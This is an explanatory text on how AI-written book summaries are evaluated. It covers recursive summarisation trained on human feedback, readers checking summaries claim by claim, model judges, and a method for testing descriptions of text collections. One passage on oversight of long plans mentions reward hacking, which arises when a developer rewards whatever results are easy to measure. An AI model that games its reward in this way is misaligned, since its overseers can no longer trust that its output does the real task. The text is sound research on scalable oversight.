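Annotators also had to judge each summary relative to its length. If one summary ran to 100 tokens and another to 200, they were to imagine that each had been written to that limit, and choose the one that used its tokens better. Otherwise they might have favoured the longer summary for containing more, and the model would have learned to write as much as the limit allowed. With this rule, length had little effect on the ratings.

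For a single passage, annotators spent about 2.5 minutes reading, then 4 minutes writing a summary or 1.5 minutes comparing two. They usually compared three summaries in pairs, so one reading served three comparisons. Higher in the tree, a demonstration took 10 to 15 minutes, and so did a set of three comparisons. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and writing its summary took another hour. Thirteen hours is 52 times as long as 15 minutes, in line with the team's estimate of a more than 50-fold saving. In the time needed for 100,000 judgements and summaries of parts, annotators could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

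Splitting the book saves this time only because the model does 223 of the 224 summarising tasks for an average book and a person is asked about one. If people wrote all 224 summaries, at 6.5 minutes per passage and at least 10 minutes for each task above that level, they would need more than 25 hours, about twice as long as reading the book and summarising it directly.

The factor of 50 would also be smaller if each reader compared many pairs of summaries of the same book. Someone who has spent 12 hours reading a novel could compare thirty pairs at five minutes each. Including the reading, each comparison would take about half an hour, only about seven times as long as one in the upper part of the tree. But thirty judgements about one novel would be less useful for training a model than thirty about different novels. The team tried having people write several different summaries of the same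 book, but found it difficult in practice.

### Forty books from 2020

To judge the final summaries, the team needed people who had read the books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the reader site Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two annotators read each book, wrote a summary of it, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. At 13 hours per annotator for each book, the test alone took about a thousand hours of work.

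The two readers of each book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better. That is higher than the agreement on Reddit posts, but the book test included models of very different quality, which made some comparisons easy.

In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, which was about the average for summaries written by people. Over 15% scored 5. Most scored 4 or less, so the model's average was well below the human average.

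Readers most often complained that the model mixed up characters. In one summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, a girl called Mo dies when a camper van crashes in the snow, but two paragraphs later she is at a wedding, sending a boy to ask her mother to dance. In the novel, Mo's friend Finn dies and watches over the others as a ghost. The two readers gave this summary 1.5 for accuracy and 2 overall. Other summaries left out the main point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* didn't mention that he became president. Readers also found that the model gave too much space to earlier material and handled flashbacks badly. Summaries of non-fiction were rated higher, and all six non-fiction titles among the 40 books were in the eleven with the best-rated summaries.

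The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did clearly better after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone, but reinforcement learning also used more data. For a fairer comparison, the team used a model with 6 billion parameters and tested it only on passages from the openings of books. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitation with 10,000 demonstrations, and it was clearly better when both methods had twice as much data. Reinforcement learning also took less human time. At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison, collecting 5,000 of each takes about 690 hours, while collecting 10,000 demonstrations takes about 1,080.

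Wu and colleagues also tested the summaries without human raters, by using them to answer questions. NarrativeQA is a collection of questions about books and film scripts, written from their Wikipedia summaries. The team gave a separate question-answering model only the tree's summaries and scored its answers by how many words they shared with the reference answers. The model scored 21.0 with the summaries from one level below the top and 18.5 with only the final summary, so the last step loses detail needed to answer the questions. The best earlier system, which searched the full text, scored 32.0. OpenAI later amended its announcement after learning of earlier work with better results.

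A high score on NarrativeQA is weak evidence that a summary is good, because GPT-3 did extremely well on it without a summary. Its training data presumably included many of the books, or discussions of them. When the team replaced names in a Harry Potter book, the summariser still changed "you-know-who" to "Voldemort". This is a good reason to trust the test on new books more.

### Judging summaries against other summaries

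Wu and colleagues told annotators to judge each summary above the passage level only against the text the model had received, which was a series of lower-level summaries. An annotator at the top of the tree could therefore judge whether the final summary was a good summary of three other summaries, but whether it was a good summary of the book also depended on the quality of all the summaries below it.

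Suppose that a murder has to be in the final summary, and that each of four steps keeps it, correctly described, with probability 0.9. The chance that it survives all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Annotators who check any one step find nine in ten of these facts intact and give good marks, but someone who has read the book finds a third of them missing or wrong. For 90% of them to reach the final summary, each step would have to keep about 97.4%. Real novels are less simple, because an important event usually comes up in several passages and so has several chances to reach the final summary. The ratings still fit the pattern, since readers of the 40 books scored the full summaries significantly lower than annotators scored any of the separate tasks.

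Mistakes can also get through every check. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". If an annotator one level up compared two summaries, one with the proposal and one without it, they should prefer the wrong one for its coverage, because a marriage proposal is important in a novel. Annotators would share this error, so asking more of them would not help.

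In the team's published example summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In the play, he buys it to kill himself. He tells the poison to come with him to Juliet's grave, "for there must I use thee", and a model given little more than that line could easily misread it. Anyone who knows the play would see the mistake at once, but an annotator who had only the lower-level summaries would have had no reason to object.

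A summary can lose important information even when no step goes wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which two people slowly fall in love, or come to resent each other, through small details scattered over many chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, and the instructions rightly penalise trivia, so annotators reward the model for dropping them all. The final summary then omits one of the book's main themes. Mystery novels cause a similar problem, because a detail in chapter two may not matter until chapter thirty. Training did not correct for this, because each task was rewarded separately. When summarising a passage, the model earned no extra reward for keeping a clue that a later task would need.

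Bad summaries low in the tree also make the human judgements above them less reliable. Annotators agreed less often when they found the input summaries less coherent. This is a problem for a method that uses human judgement to improve the model, because the judgements are least reliable where the model most needs improvement.

The team would have preferred annotators to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as a guide and checking the text when something seemed odd. This is closer to recursive reward modelling, where the evaluator judges the novel and uses the helper's plot summary as an aid. They decided against it because their models could take in so little text, and because it would have complicated both the software and the annotators' work.

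In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tested the equivalent change for the model that writes the summaries. They used Llama 3.1 models on 194 books published after 2022 and 151 sets of US court documents, each over 100,000 tokens long. At each merge, the model received passages from the source, either alongside the lower summaries or in place of them. Both approaches generally beat merging the summaries alone. The version that most often did best gave the model key sentences picked out from the source, together with the summaries.

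For the smaller model, replacing the summaries with source passages raised one measure of faithfulness on books by about ten points. That measure compares a summary with the source text, so it would tend to favour a summary built from the source's own sentences. Ou and Lapata used automatic scores, so we can't tell from the experiment how much having the same passages would help annotators.

A more flexible way of splitting the task might also help. If chapter two mentions a character whom the summary of chapter one left out, a model could query another model that has chapter one to find out who that is. Wu and colleagues tried something in this direction on 100 NarrativeQA questions. They gave the model the question at every step and told it to answer or, failing that, keep whatever was relevant. By their own count, the results clearly answered 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary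 summaries. But the whole tree has to run again for every question.

### Training on the whole tree

Training on tasks from the whole tree didn't improve results on full books, even though it included the upper levels, where the model's errors accumulate. Models trained only on the first group of passages and the task directly above them did about as well on full books as models trained on the whole tree, and the last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

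Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons. They had not tuned the largest models much, because of the cost. The summaries fed into upper tasks may have been too poor for annotators to judge well. The mixture of tasks may also have been wrong, since passages make up about nine in ten tasks in a real tree but made up only about a third in this phase of training. Consistent with this, an earlier whole-tree model had got worse at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones. But the last model got worse at every level, which the mixture doesn't explain well, and the team could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

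The project therefore shows that judgements from the bottom of the tree are useful for training. It gives little evidence that judgements from the top, where annotators were furthest from the book, added anything.

### How the human work grows with the book

The same result means that annotation can cost less. In the phase that used only the first group of tasks, annotators saw 10 to 13 passages from the opening of each book, about a twentieth of an average novel. What the model learned from those passages carried over to the rest of the book.

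The main reason to care about the method as a form of oversight is that the human data it requires may not grow with the length of the book at all, or may grow only with the number of levels in the tree, which is roughly the logarithm of the length. If annotators judge whole summaries, they have to read ten times as much for a book ten times as long. In the tree, the longer book has ten times as many passages but only about one more level, and annotators still judge one small task at a time.

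For novels, this advantage mostly saves money. A person can read a novel in 12 hours, and a model trained on enough such readings would probably write better summaries than the tree does. The method matters more for outputs that nobody can review in full, such as a large, complicated plan. Without a way to split the judgement, a developer would have to carry out the plan and reward whatever results were easy to measure, which encourages reward hacking.

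A larger tree still has more steps at which facts can disappear. With five steps at 0.9 each, the figure falls from 0.66 to 0.59. Novels are also unusually convenient because every task in the tree is of the same kind. Wu and colleagues mention a research report on responses to climate change, which might split into questions about how much reducing food waste helps and how to get countries to cooperate. A model that learned to answer the first question would not necessarily be any better at the second, so annotators might have to judge answers to each kind of question.

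### Models that can take in the whole book

The tree dealt with two limits. GPT-3 couldn't take in a whole book, and reading one took annotators too long. The first limit no longer applies to ordinary novels, which a model can now summarise without a tree. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a context window of a million tokens for that model, which was released in November 2026. That is nearly 500 times as large as the window Wu's team had to work with.

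One-pass summaries have their own faults. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 150 novels of up to 488,101 tokens. They used another model to match each sentence of these summaries, and of the novels' Wikipedia plot summaries, to the chapters it described. The best models covered the books about as fully as people did. GPT 5.4's summaries skipped 17% of chapters on average, and Wikipedia's skipped 22%. But most models emphasised the end of the book more than people did, and this bias was stronger when they had the full text than when they worked from memory with only the title and author.

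GPT 5.4's summaries focused slightly more on later chapters than Wikipedia's did. On a scale from 0 for the first chapter to 1 for the last, sentences from GPT 5.4 covered chapters at an average position of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for Wikipedia. Readers in 2021 reported the opposite problem, that the model tested then dwelt too much on earlier material. As with omissions, only an annotator who knew the whole book would notice this kind of imbalance.

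Researchers now often ask a language model to judge summaries. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two models wrote from the full text of well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. Model judges usually preferred the ones based on the text, but for some books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, they often preferred the ones from memory. The paper suggests that very long, poetic or structurally complex works are still hard for models to summarise. But the judges may have been mistaken, and the paper recommends a check by human experts.

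*LongNovel* (2026) tested several model judges on 600 summaries of long stretches of fiction. Half the summaries contained errors. For stretches of about 100,000 tokens, the best judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.2 reached 0.74 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.67. A majority vote of the three did no better than DeepSeek-v4-flash alone. Each accuracy figure comes from only 100 summaries, so it could easily be off by about 0.08. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

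*LongNovel* also tried judging in parts. It cut each summary into small pieces, matched each piece to the relevant section of the novel, and passed the summary only if every piece passed. GPT-5.2 gained a point or two from this, but DeepSeek-v3, a weaker judge, fell from nearly 0.7 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Splitting a summary makes each decision easier but requires more decisions, and *LongNovel* attributes the drop to the errors adding up. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of correct pieces would reject 64% of fully correct summaries with 20 pieces each.

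It matters how the judgements of the parts are combined. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) studied how well models judge the books themselves, using 600 new books and their readers' ratings and reviews. Judging each part separately and combining the results worked better than revising one running judgement while going through the book, and so did judging from a summary. Separate judgements were better on details, and using a summary was cheaper. The summary result suggests that a good summary can stand in for a book to some extent, but someone still has to establish that the summary is good.

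The tree also let annotators trace a doubtful fact in the final summary down through the levels to the passage it came from. With a one-pass summary, an annotator who doubts a sentence has to search the whole book for its source or have read the book already.

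## Checking a book summary claim by claim with people who have read the book

Someone who has read a novel can often tell at once that a summary of it is wrong, and knows roughly where to look for the proof. But paying people to read the novel is expensive, since it took annotators about 12 hours per novel in the test by Wu and colleagues. Later researchers avoided that cost by hiring people who had already read the book for pleasure. They also split each summary into single claims, so that an annotator could check each one against the text.

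### Readers who had already finished the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, combined the two ideas to check summaries of 26 works of fiction. They worked in five steps:

1. They recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork who said they had read books from 2023 or 2024, then bought electronic copies of 26 of those books. Readers of famous novels would have been easier to find, but models may remember those from training.
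2. Five models summarised each book, using a version of the merging method that Wu and colleagues had introduced.
3. GPT-4 split each summary into claims. A claim had to make sense without the rest of the summary, so names replaced pronouns, and it had to include the time, place and cause where possible. The researchers checked 100 claims and found that every one came from its summary, with nothing added.
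4. The reader marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They gave reasons and quoted evidence from the book, which they could consult as they worked.
5. The reader commented on each summary as a whole, including anything it left out.

One reader judged all five summaries of a book in about 11 hours for $200, or a little over two hours and $40 per summary. The whole project cost $5,200 and covered 3,158 claims in 130 summaries, at about five and a half minutes per claim.

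The work took about 11 hours per book. It would have taken about 23 if the readers had first needed 12 hours to read each book, so hiring people who had already read it roughly halved the time. Splitting the summaries into claims probably didn't save time, since a reader can give a summary an overall mark in minutes. But the extra time gave the researchers a record of which claims were wrong, why, and which passages showed it.

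The saving applies only to books that people choose to read. A developer can find readers of a recent romance or thriller, but few people will have read a long technical report for pleasure.

### What the readers found

Claude 3 Opus did best, with 91% of its claims marked faithful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo reached 78%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 72% and Mixtral 69%. All of these models are now old. Some of their mistakes came from text outside the story, as when a model confused characters with people named in the pages after the ending.

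Even 91% leaves few summaries free of errors. Claude's had about 23 claims each, and if mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all 23 right would be

0.91²³ ≈ 0.11

or about one summary in nine. At 78% and 26 claims, it would be less than one in 500. Only five summaries in the whole project had every claim marked faithful.

The readers marked 247 claims unfaithful. Kim and colleagues set aside 42 that were unclear and sorted the other 205. About 39% were wrong about the state of a character or relationship, and 32% were wrong about an event. In 37% of cases, the book directly contradicted the claim. One summary described a character's brief affair with a doctor, when the book states that the two are married. But 50.2% of the false claims needed indirect reasoning to refute. In a summary of another book, a character stirs up tension with a palace servant. The reader answered that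 the scene only showed someone being protective, and that nothing in the book implied any tension.

An annotator who hadn't read the book could refute the claim about the affair by searching for the doctor's name. Searching would help much less with the claim about the palace servant, because the annotator would have to understand the people in the scene. It also helps little with claims about events that never happen. One summary had a mother confront the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. The reader's only reason for rejecting this was that the confrontation never happens, and a person has to know the entire book to be sure of that.

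### What a list of claims leaves out

All the claims come from the summary, so marking them can't show what the summary omits. A summary consisting of one true sentence about the first chapter would score 100%. In their general comments, readers complained of omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. Each model left out key events in between a third and two-thirds of its summaries.

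Checking a summary claim by claim also misses problems of order and emphasis, because a summary can have these problems even when each statement in it is true. Readers found faults in the chronology of 33% to 62% of summaries, and at least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book.

Claims about themes raise a different problem, because they are hard to support with a quotation. One reader could tell immediately whether a book dealt with the scars of colonialism, but struggled to find a passage that proved it. Another, checking claims about writing style and intent, remarked that "an accurate citation would be the whole book". Literary critics do quote evidence for such claims. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) took 292 passages of published criticism, removed a quotation from each, and asked models to supply it from the full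 novel. The models struggled with subtle literary cues. Even a well-chosen quotation shows only that an interpretation has some support, and other chapters may contain evidence against it.

One way to measure omissions is to start from the book instead of the summary. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, had GPT-4o list the themes, supporting ideas and details in 4,000-token sections of 16 novels. They then gave other models a whole novel and a question about one section, and calculated

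recall = listed facts that the answer includes / all listed facts

GPT-4o did the judging, using only the section and its list. Its verdicts matched experts' more than 90% of the time and cost up to 25 times less than those of an existing automatic method.

This works well for questions about a known section. For a summary of the whole book, someone would still have to pick out the facts that matter from the roughly 1,400 listed for an average novel. Deng and colleagues also argue that annotators who have read a book judge from memory and so can't check fine details. That criticism is too strong for *FABLES*, whose readers had the text available and quoted from it.

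### Judging coherence without the book

Some faults are visible in the summary itself. In *BOOOOKSCORE*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) hired four experienced proofreaders to read summaries of 100 new books without seeing the books. The proofreaders highlighted anything confusing and wrote a question about it, such as who "a mysterious man" was. Checking each summary took about half an hour and cost $15, so two summaries per book cost $3,000 in total.

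The proofreaders marked 1,193 passages, which the researchers sorted into eight kinds of error:

- missing information about a person, place or object
- missing information about an event
- missing causes or motives
- sudden jumps in the story
- irrelevant details
- unclear or incorrect language
- contradictions
- repetition

GPT-4 then learned the task from two fully marked examples in its prompt. It checks a summary one sentence at a time, and the score is

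BooookScore = sentences with no error found / all sentences

A summary with 20 sentences, two of them confusing, scores 0.9.

To test the method, the proofreaders judged whether marked passages from books they hadn't worked on were really confusing. They agreed with 79.7% of the marks made by people and 78.2% of those made by GPT-4, which is good evidence that GPT-4's marks are about as reasonable as a person's. Chang and colleagues couldn't measure how many confusing passages GPT-4 misses, because they had no complete list of errors.

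They estimate that the automatic score saved $15,000 and 500 hours of human work, based on the proofreaders' rates for checking 1,000 more summaries. Their comparison of different models and settings cost $10,000 in model fees. Some of that paid for writing the summaries rather than scoring them, so the net financial saving is between $5,000 and $15,000.

Checking a summary for coherence sometimes exposes a factual mistake. One summary appeared to have a mother marrying her own son, and the proofreader asked how that could be. But a coherent summary gets a perfect score of 1 even if it gets the story wrong, and the researchers left measuring faithfulness to the book for later work.

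Coherence has also become a poor guide to which summary is better. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate summaries of several kinds of material, including very long documents, written by five recent models and by human writers. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher than the models' summaries for informativeness and faithfulness. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher than the human writers for coherence, so an annotator who considered only coherence would prefer the less faithful summaries.

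### Authors judging summaries of their own stories

A story's author usually knows it best. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to judge AI summaries of their own short stories. The 25 stories, the longest just under 10,000 tokens, were unpublished, so no model could have seen them in training, and the writers needed to read only the summaries. The writers rated coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis from 1 to 4. GPT-4 got full marks for faithfulness on 44% of its summaries, Claude 2.1 on 30% and Llama 2 on 8%.

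The stories' authors caught errors that a quick check against the text could easily miss. At the end of one story, the narrator stays on a mountain and says, "The cold settled into me". The author meant that the narrator dies there, but according to the summary, the narrator decided to stay. In another story, an unreliable narrator says that he wants a small, normal life and that a girl he has met is just like him. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life. An annotator could find quotations to support that claim, but the author knew that readers weren't supposed to believe the narrator.

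Authors know what they meant, so they may blame a summary for missing something they never made clear on the page. A careful reader may be a fairer judge of what the text supports. Having authors judge summaries is also hard to do on a larger scale, because they must be willing to let AI companies process their unpublished work.

The automatic methods agreed poorly with the writers' ratings. BooookScore gave the three models almost the same average, between 0.93 and 0.95, although the writers found Llama 2's summaries clearly less coherent. Its scores did not correlate significantly with theirs (r = 0.11). A model judge that checked claims in the style of *FABLES* gave all three models an average of 0.99 for faithfulness, and its scores correlated only weakly with the writers' (0.29). Claude, asked the same question as the writers, gave 85% of summaries full marks for faithfulness, while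 the writers gave full marks to 27%.

### Errors that careful annotators miss

So far, human labels have served as the standard for judging models. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested how reliable such labels are, using 96 summaries of stories that averaged only 767 words. Three Upwork freelancers marked each summary sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the story, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. The freelancers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). By their labels, 63.5% of the summaries were faithful.

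Three of the researchers then judged the summaries themselves and discussed every disagreement until they settled it, which took about ten hours. Separately, three new freelancers decided whether each possible error flagged by GPT-4 was real. After merging the results and removing false alarms from the GPT-4 method, the researchers found that only 37.5% of the summaries were faithful.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Faithful summaries rejected, out of 36 |
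| --- | --- | --- |
| Freelancers marking each sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers shown GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The zeros occur because the researchers accepted every error the first two methods found. Even so, the freelancers with near-perfect agreement missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The errors were often small but clear once someone pointed them out. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but the summary has one man do both.

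The overlap between methods gives a rough idea of how many errors remain. The researchers found 24 of the freelancers' 35 unfaithful summaries, or 69%. If they caught the same share of all unfaithful summaries, their total of 43 implies 43 / 0.69 ≈ 63 overall. This estimate is close to the 60 in the merged list, but it assumes that an error one group missed was no harder for the other to find. Subtle errors are probably hard for everyone to find, so the true number is likely higher.

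These annotators could read the whole story in a few minutes, so lack of time doesn't explain what they missed. A reader checking 120 claims about a novel they finished months ago is unlikely to do better, which suggests the *FABLES* figures for faithful claims are somewhat too high.

The choice of annotators also matters. In an early trial with a single label per summary, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers called 97% of the summaries faithful, Upwork freelancers 64%, and the researchers 45%.

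### One label for many sentences

By the usual definition, a summary is unfaithful if any sentence in it is false. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether people apply that rule when they give a summary a single label. They took four collections of labelled summaries, had five language models judge each sentence, and combined the sentence scores by taking the minimum and, separately, the mean. The minimum is 0 if any sentence is false, while the mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two true sentences and one false one gets 0.67.

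The mean correlated more strongly with the labels for all five model judges on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. This suggests that annotators often pass a summary that is mostly right.

Another possible explanation is that the model judges were unreliable. A single mistake by a judge can turn the minimum from 1 to 0 but changes the mean much less, so unreliable judges would also favour the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how unreliable the judges would have to be to produce the result, and all five were below that level in a check of 492 sentences. A bigger problem is that the clearest result came from a collection called HaluEval. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, list ChatGPT as HaluEval's annotator, so we can learn little about people from that result.

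The manual review is more convincing. The researchers looked at summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had rejected the same sentence or sentences. Outside HaluEval, a reviewer confirmed 37 of 51 rejected sentences as unfaithful. The short-story writers provide more direct evidence. After giving a summary full marks for faithfulness, the score for a summary in which everything is correct, they highlighted an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in it.

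Asking about each sentence reduces the problem but may not remove it. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with human labels for sentences and model judgements of the smaller claims inside them. Splitting sentences into smaller claims is therefore worth the effort, though even the claims in *FABLES* sometimes contained several statements. Readers marked 7% to 17% of the *FABLES* claims as only partly supported, depending on the model.

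### Claims that are neither clearly right nor wrong

Some disagreements occur because the instructions don't say what counts as support. For example, one news article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Anyone who follows golf knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, but the article doesn't explain this.

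Ding and colleagues gave such cases their own category. If D is the source document, E is outside knowledge and s is a sentence in the summary, then

- s is supported if D implies s
- s depends on outside knowledge if D alone doesn't imply s, but D and E together do

Two graduate students applied this scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries of short documents. They marked 74% as faithful, about 15% as unfaithful, 9% as dependent on outside knowledge and fewer than 1% as ambiguously worded. For GPT-5's summaries, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were either dependent on outside knowledge or ambiguous. An annotator who accepts outside knowledge would report an error rate close to 6%, while a strict one could report about 22% for the same summaries.

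The choice of evidence can change which summaries look best. On Liu and colleagues' science-news material, human-written summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence. The writers had explained technical terms for ordinary readers, and their scores recovered once outside sources counted too.

With fiction, more of the disagreement is about interpretation. In *FABLES*, 7% of the false claims were subjective, such as a claim about whether a character really tries to face up to his past, and 6% needed information from outside the book. One summary called *Wildfire* the first book in its series. The reader knew it was the second, although the book doesn't say so. Having several readers vote would help with ordinary oversights, but the developer still has to decide whether outside knowledge is allowed.

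### Can a model check the claims instead?

At $40 per summary, readers are too expensive for routine use during training. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested whether models could replace them on 723 claims from seven of the books, 69 of which readers had marked unfaithful. They scored each model by its F1 on the unfaithful claims, which combines the share of those claims it catches with the share of its rejections that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. Claude 3 Opus scored 58.2 with the whole book in its prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.6. When GPT-4 Turbo had only the quotations that readers had chosen as evidence, it scored 25.9. Readers know the rest of the book, and without that context a quotation often isn't enough to judge a claim.

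With so few false claims, a judge can look accurate by accepting nearly everything. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test, NoCha, that prevents this. Readers of 67 recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, and a model earns credit only if it labels both correctly. One pair is about whether a character can work out what kind of portal a key opens. She can't, because the "key" is really a cure for a poison. A judge that always answers "true" gets half the individual claims right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs.

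Models from 2024 did much better on pairs that depended on a single sentence than on pairs that required reasoning about the whole book. Karpinska and colleagues also found that the models' explanations were often wrong even when their answers were right, so an annotator who relied on an explanation could be misled even when the verdict was correct.

Newer models do better on some tests, but the results are hard to compare with the 2024 score. The best judge in *LongNovel* had a balanced accuracy of 0.83. If it passed 83% of true claims and caught 83% of false ones, then on the 723 claims from *FABLES* it would catch 57 of the 69 false claims but also reject 111 true ones. Because most of the claims are true, only about a third of its rejections would be correct, and its F1 would be 48, lower than Claude 3 Opus scored in 2024. This doesn't mean that the newer model is worse, since *LongNovel*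 judged whole summaries and half of them contained errors.

Many of the errors in *LongNovel* were also artificial. The researchers had models rewrite accurate summaries to include one of eight kinds of mistake, such as a wrong name or a reversed cause. These errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make naturally. Training on similar examples raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.48 to 0.76 on the longest texts. The model still reached 0.71 when its training examples came only from models' natural mistakes, so most of the gain didn't depend on having seen planted errors.

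The judges' mistakes resemble the difficulties readers described. Some couldn't connect a series of actions or conversations with a correct general description of them. Others rejected accurate statements because the wording had changed, or "corrected" a sentence by repeating it exactly.

Length remains a problem in other tests. *Too Long, Didn’t Model* (2026) asked seven models about the plot, setting and passage of time in novels, and none was reliable beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average book in *FABLES*. In Ding and colleagues' test on short documents, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 70.4 on unfaithful sentences after they removed the uncertain cases. None of these later tests used the *FABLES* claims, so they don't measure how far model judges have improved on that task since 2024.

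A developer may not need a model that can judge every claim. They can use a small set of careful human judgements to correct a model judge's average score statistically, or have the model handle the easy claims and leave the rest to people. Ding and colleagues tried the second approach, using models to pick out sentences that the source supports explicitly. With access to relevant web pages, GPT-5 put more than 60% of sentences in this group, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. If the same were true of novels, readers would have to check fewer than ten of the 24 claims in a typical *FABLES* summary, which would take less than an hour instead of more than two. The saving would probably be smaller, because summaries of novels contain many claims that the book never states outright.

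## Testing a description of a whole distribution on pairs of samples

As with the news stories about sport, no single text can confirm or refute a claim that one collection is more military-related than another, whereas a reader can check most claims in a book summary against a passage. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, a separate paper from their work on database queries, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) turned such claims into many small questions that an annotator can answer in seconds.

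A natural-language hypothesis is a phrase, such as "is military-related", that is claimed to be truer of one collection of texts than of another. Zhong and colleagues wanted such phrases for cases where nobody has time to read both collections. A researcher might want to know what activates a neuron in a neural network, how this year's tweets about the pandemic differ from last year's, or how the data a model receives in use differ from its training data.

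### One question about two texts

To test a hypothesis s, you draw one text at random from each collection and ask which of the two fits s better. Call the collection that s is meant to describe D₁ and the other D₀. Then

h_s(x₁, x₀) = 1 if people consider x₁ more s than x₀, and 0 otherwise

CA(h_s) = the average of h_s(x₁, x₀) over random pairs, with x₁ from D₁ and x₀ from D₀

Crowdworkers decide each h_s by majority vote. CA, or classification accuracy, measures how often a person could tell which text came from which collection using only the phrase. A useless phrase scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Comparing two texts also allows tests of phrases about degree, such as "is longer", which can't be judged from one sentence alone.

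The phrase does have to describe individual texts. Language models often propose phrases like "is more likely to include slang", but *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) points out that it makes no sense to ask whether one text is more likely to include slang. The phrase has to be "includes slang", and comparing samples from the two distributions tests whether that is true more often of one than the other.

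Suppose 60% of the texts in D₁ and 20% of those in D₀ are military-related. Many pairs will then be ties, where both texts fit the phrase or neither does. Read literally, the definition scores a tie as 0. But an annotator who had to choose would guess and be right half the time, so ½ is a more sensible score, and Zhong and colleagues used it when they had a model judge the pairs.

| Which text is military-related | Share of pairs | Score |
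| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the one from D₁ | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | ½ |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | ½ |
| Only the one from D₀ | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 0 |

The average is 0.48 + 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.70. For any property that a text either has or lacks, the same sum works out to

CA = ½ + (p₁ − p₀) / 2

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of each collection that have the property. A CA of 0.70 therefore means a gap of 40 percentage points, and a CA of 0.55 means a gap of 10.

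Zhong and colleagues used 400 random pairs for each phrase. In the example, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average of 400 scores has a standard error of 0.32 / √400 ≈ 0.016. Nearly every test of this size would give an estimate between 0.67 and 0.73.

A person who instead reads five texts from each collection will find equal numbers of military texts in the two about 10% of the time, and more in the wrong collection about 4% of the time. So even with this very large difference, they will see no difference or a reversed one about one time in seven. If the true shares are 30% and 20%, this will happen half the time. The 400 pairs would still detect that smaller difference, because a CA of 0.55 is more than three standard errors above 0.5.

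### Asking in both orders

Zhong and colleagues say in their conference slides that human judgements of 100 pairs cost about $10 per phrase. Their system considers 60 phrases each time it compares two collections. With 400 pairs per phrase, human judgements would cost $2,400 per comparison, or nearly $130,000 for the 54 comparisons in their evaluation. They therefore trained a model, which they call the verifier, to predict people's answers.

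The verifier was a question-answering model called UnifiedQA, with 11 billion parameters. It received two sentences, A and B, and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" V is 1 if it answered yes and 0 if it answered no, with the first text after s taking the place of sentence A. The team asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and combined the answers:

ĥ_s(x₁, x₀) = ½ × (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

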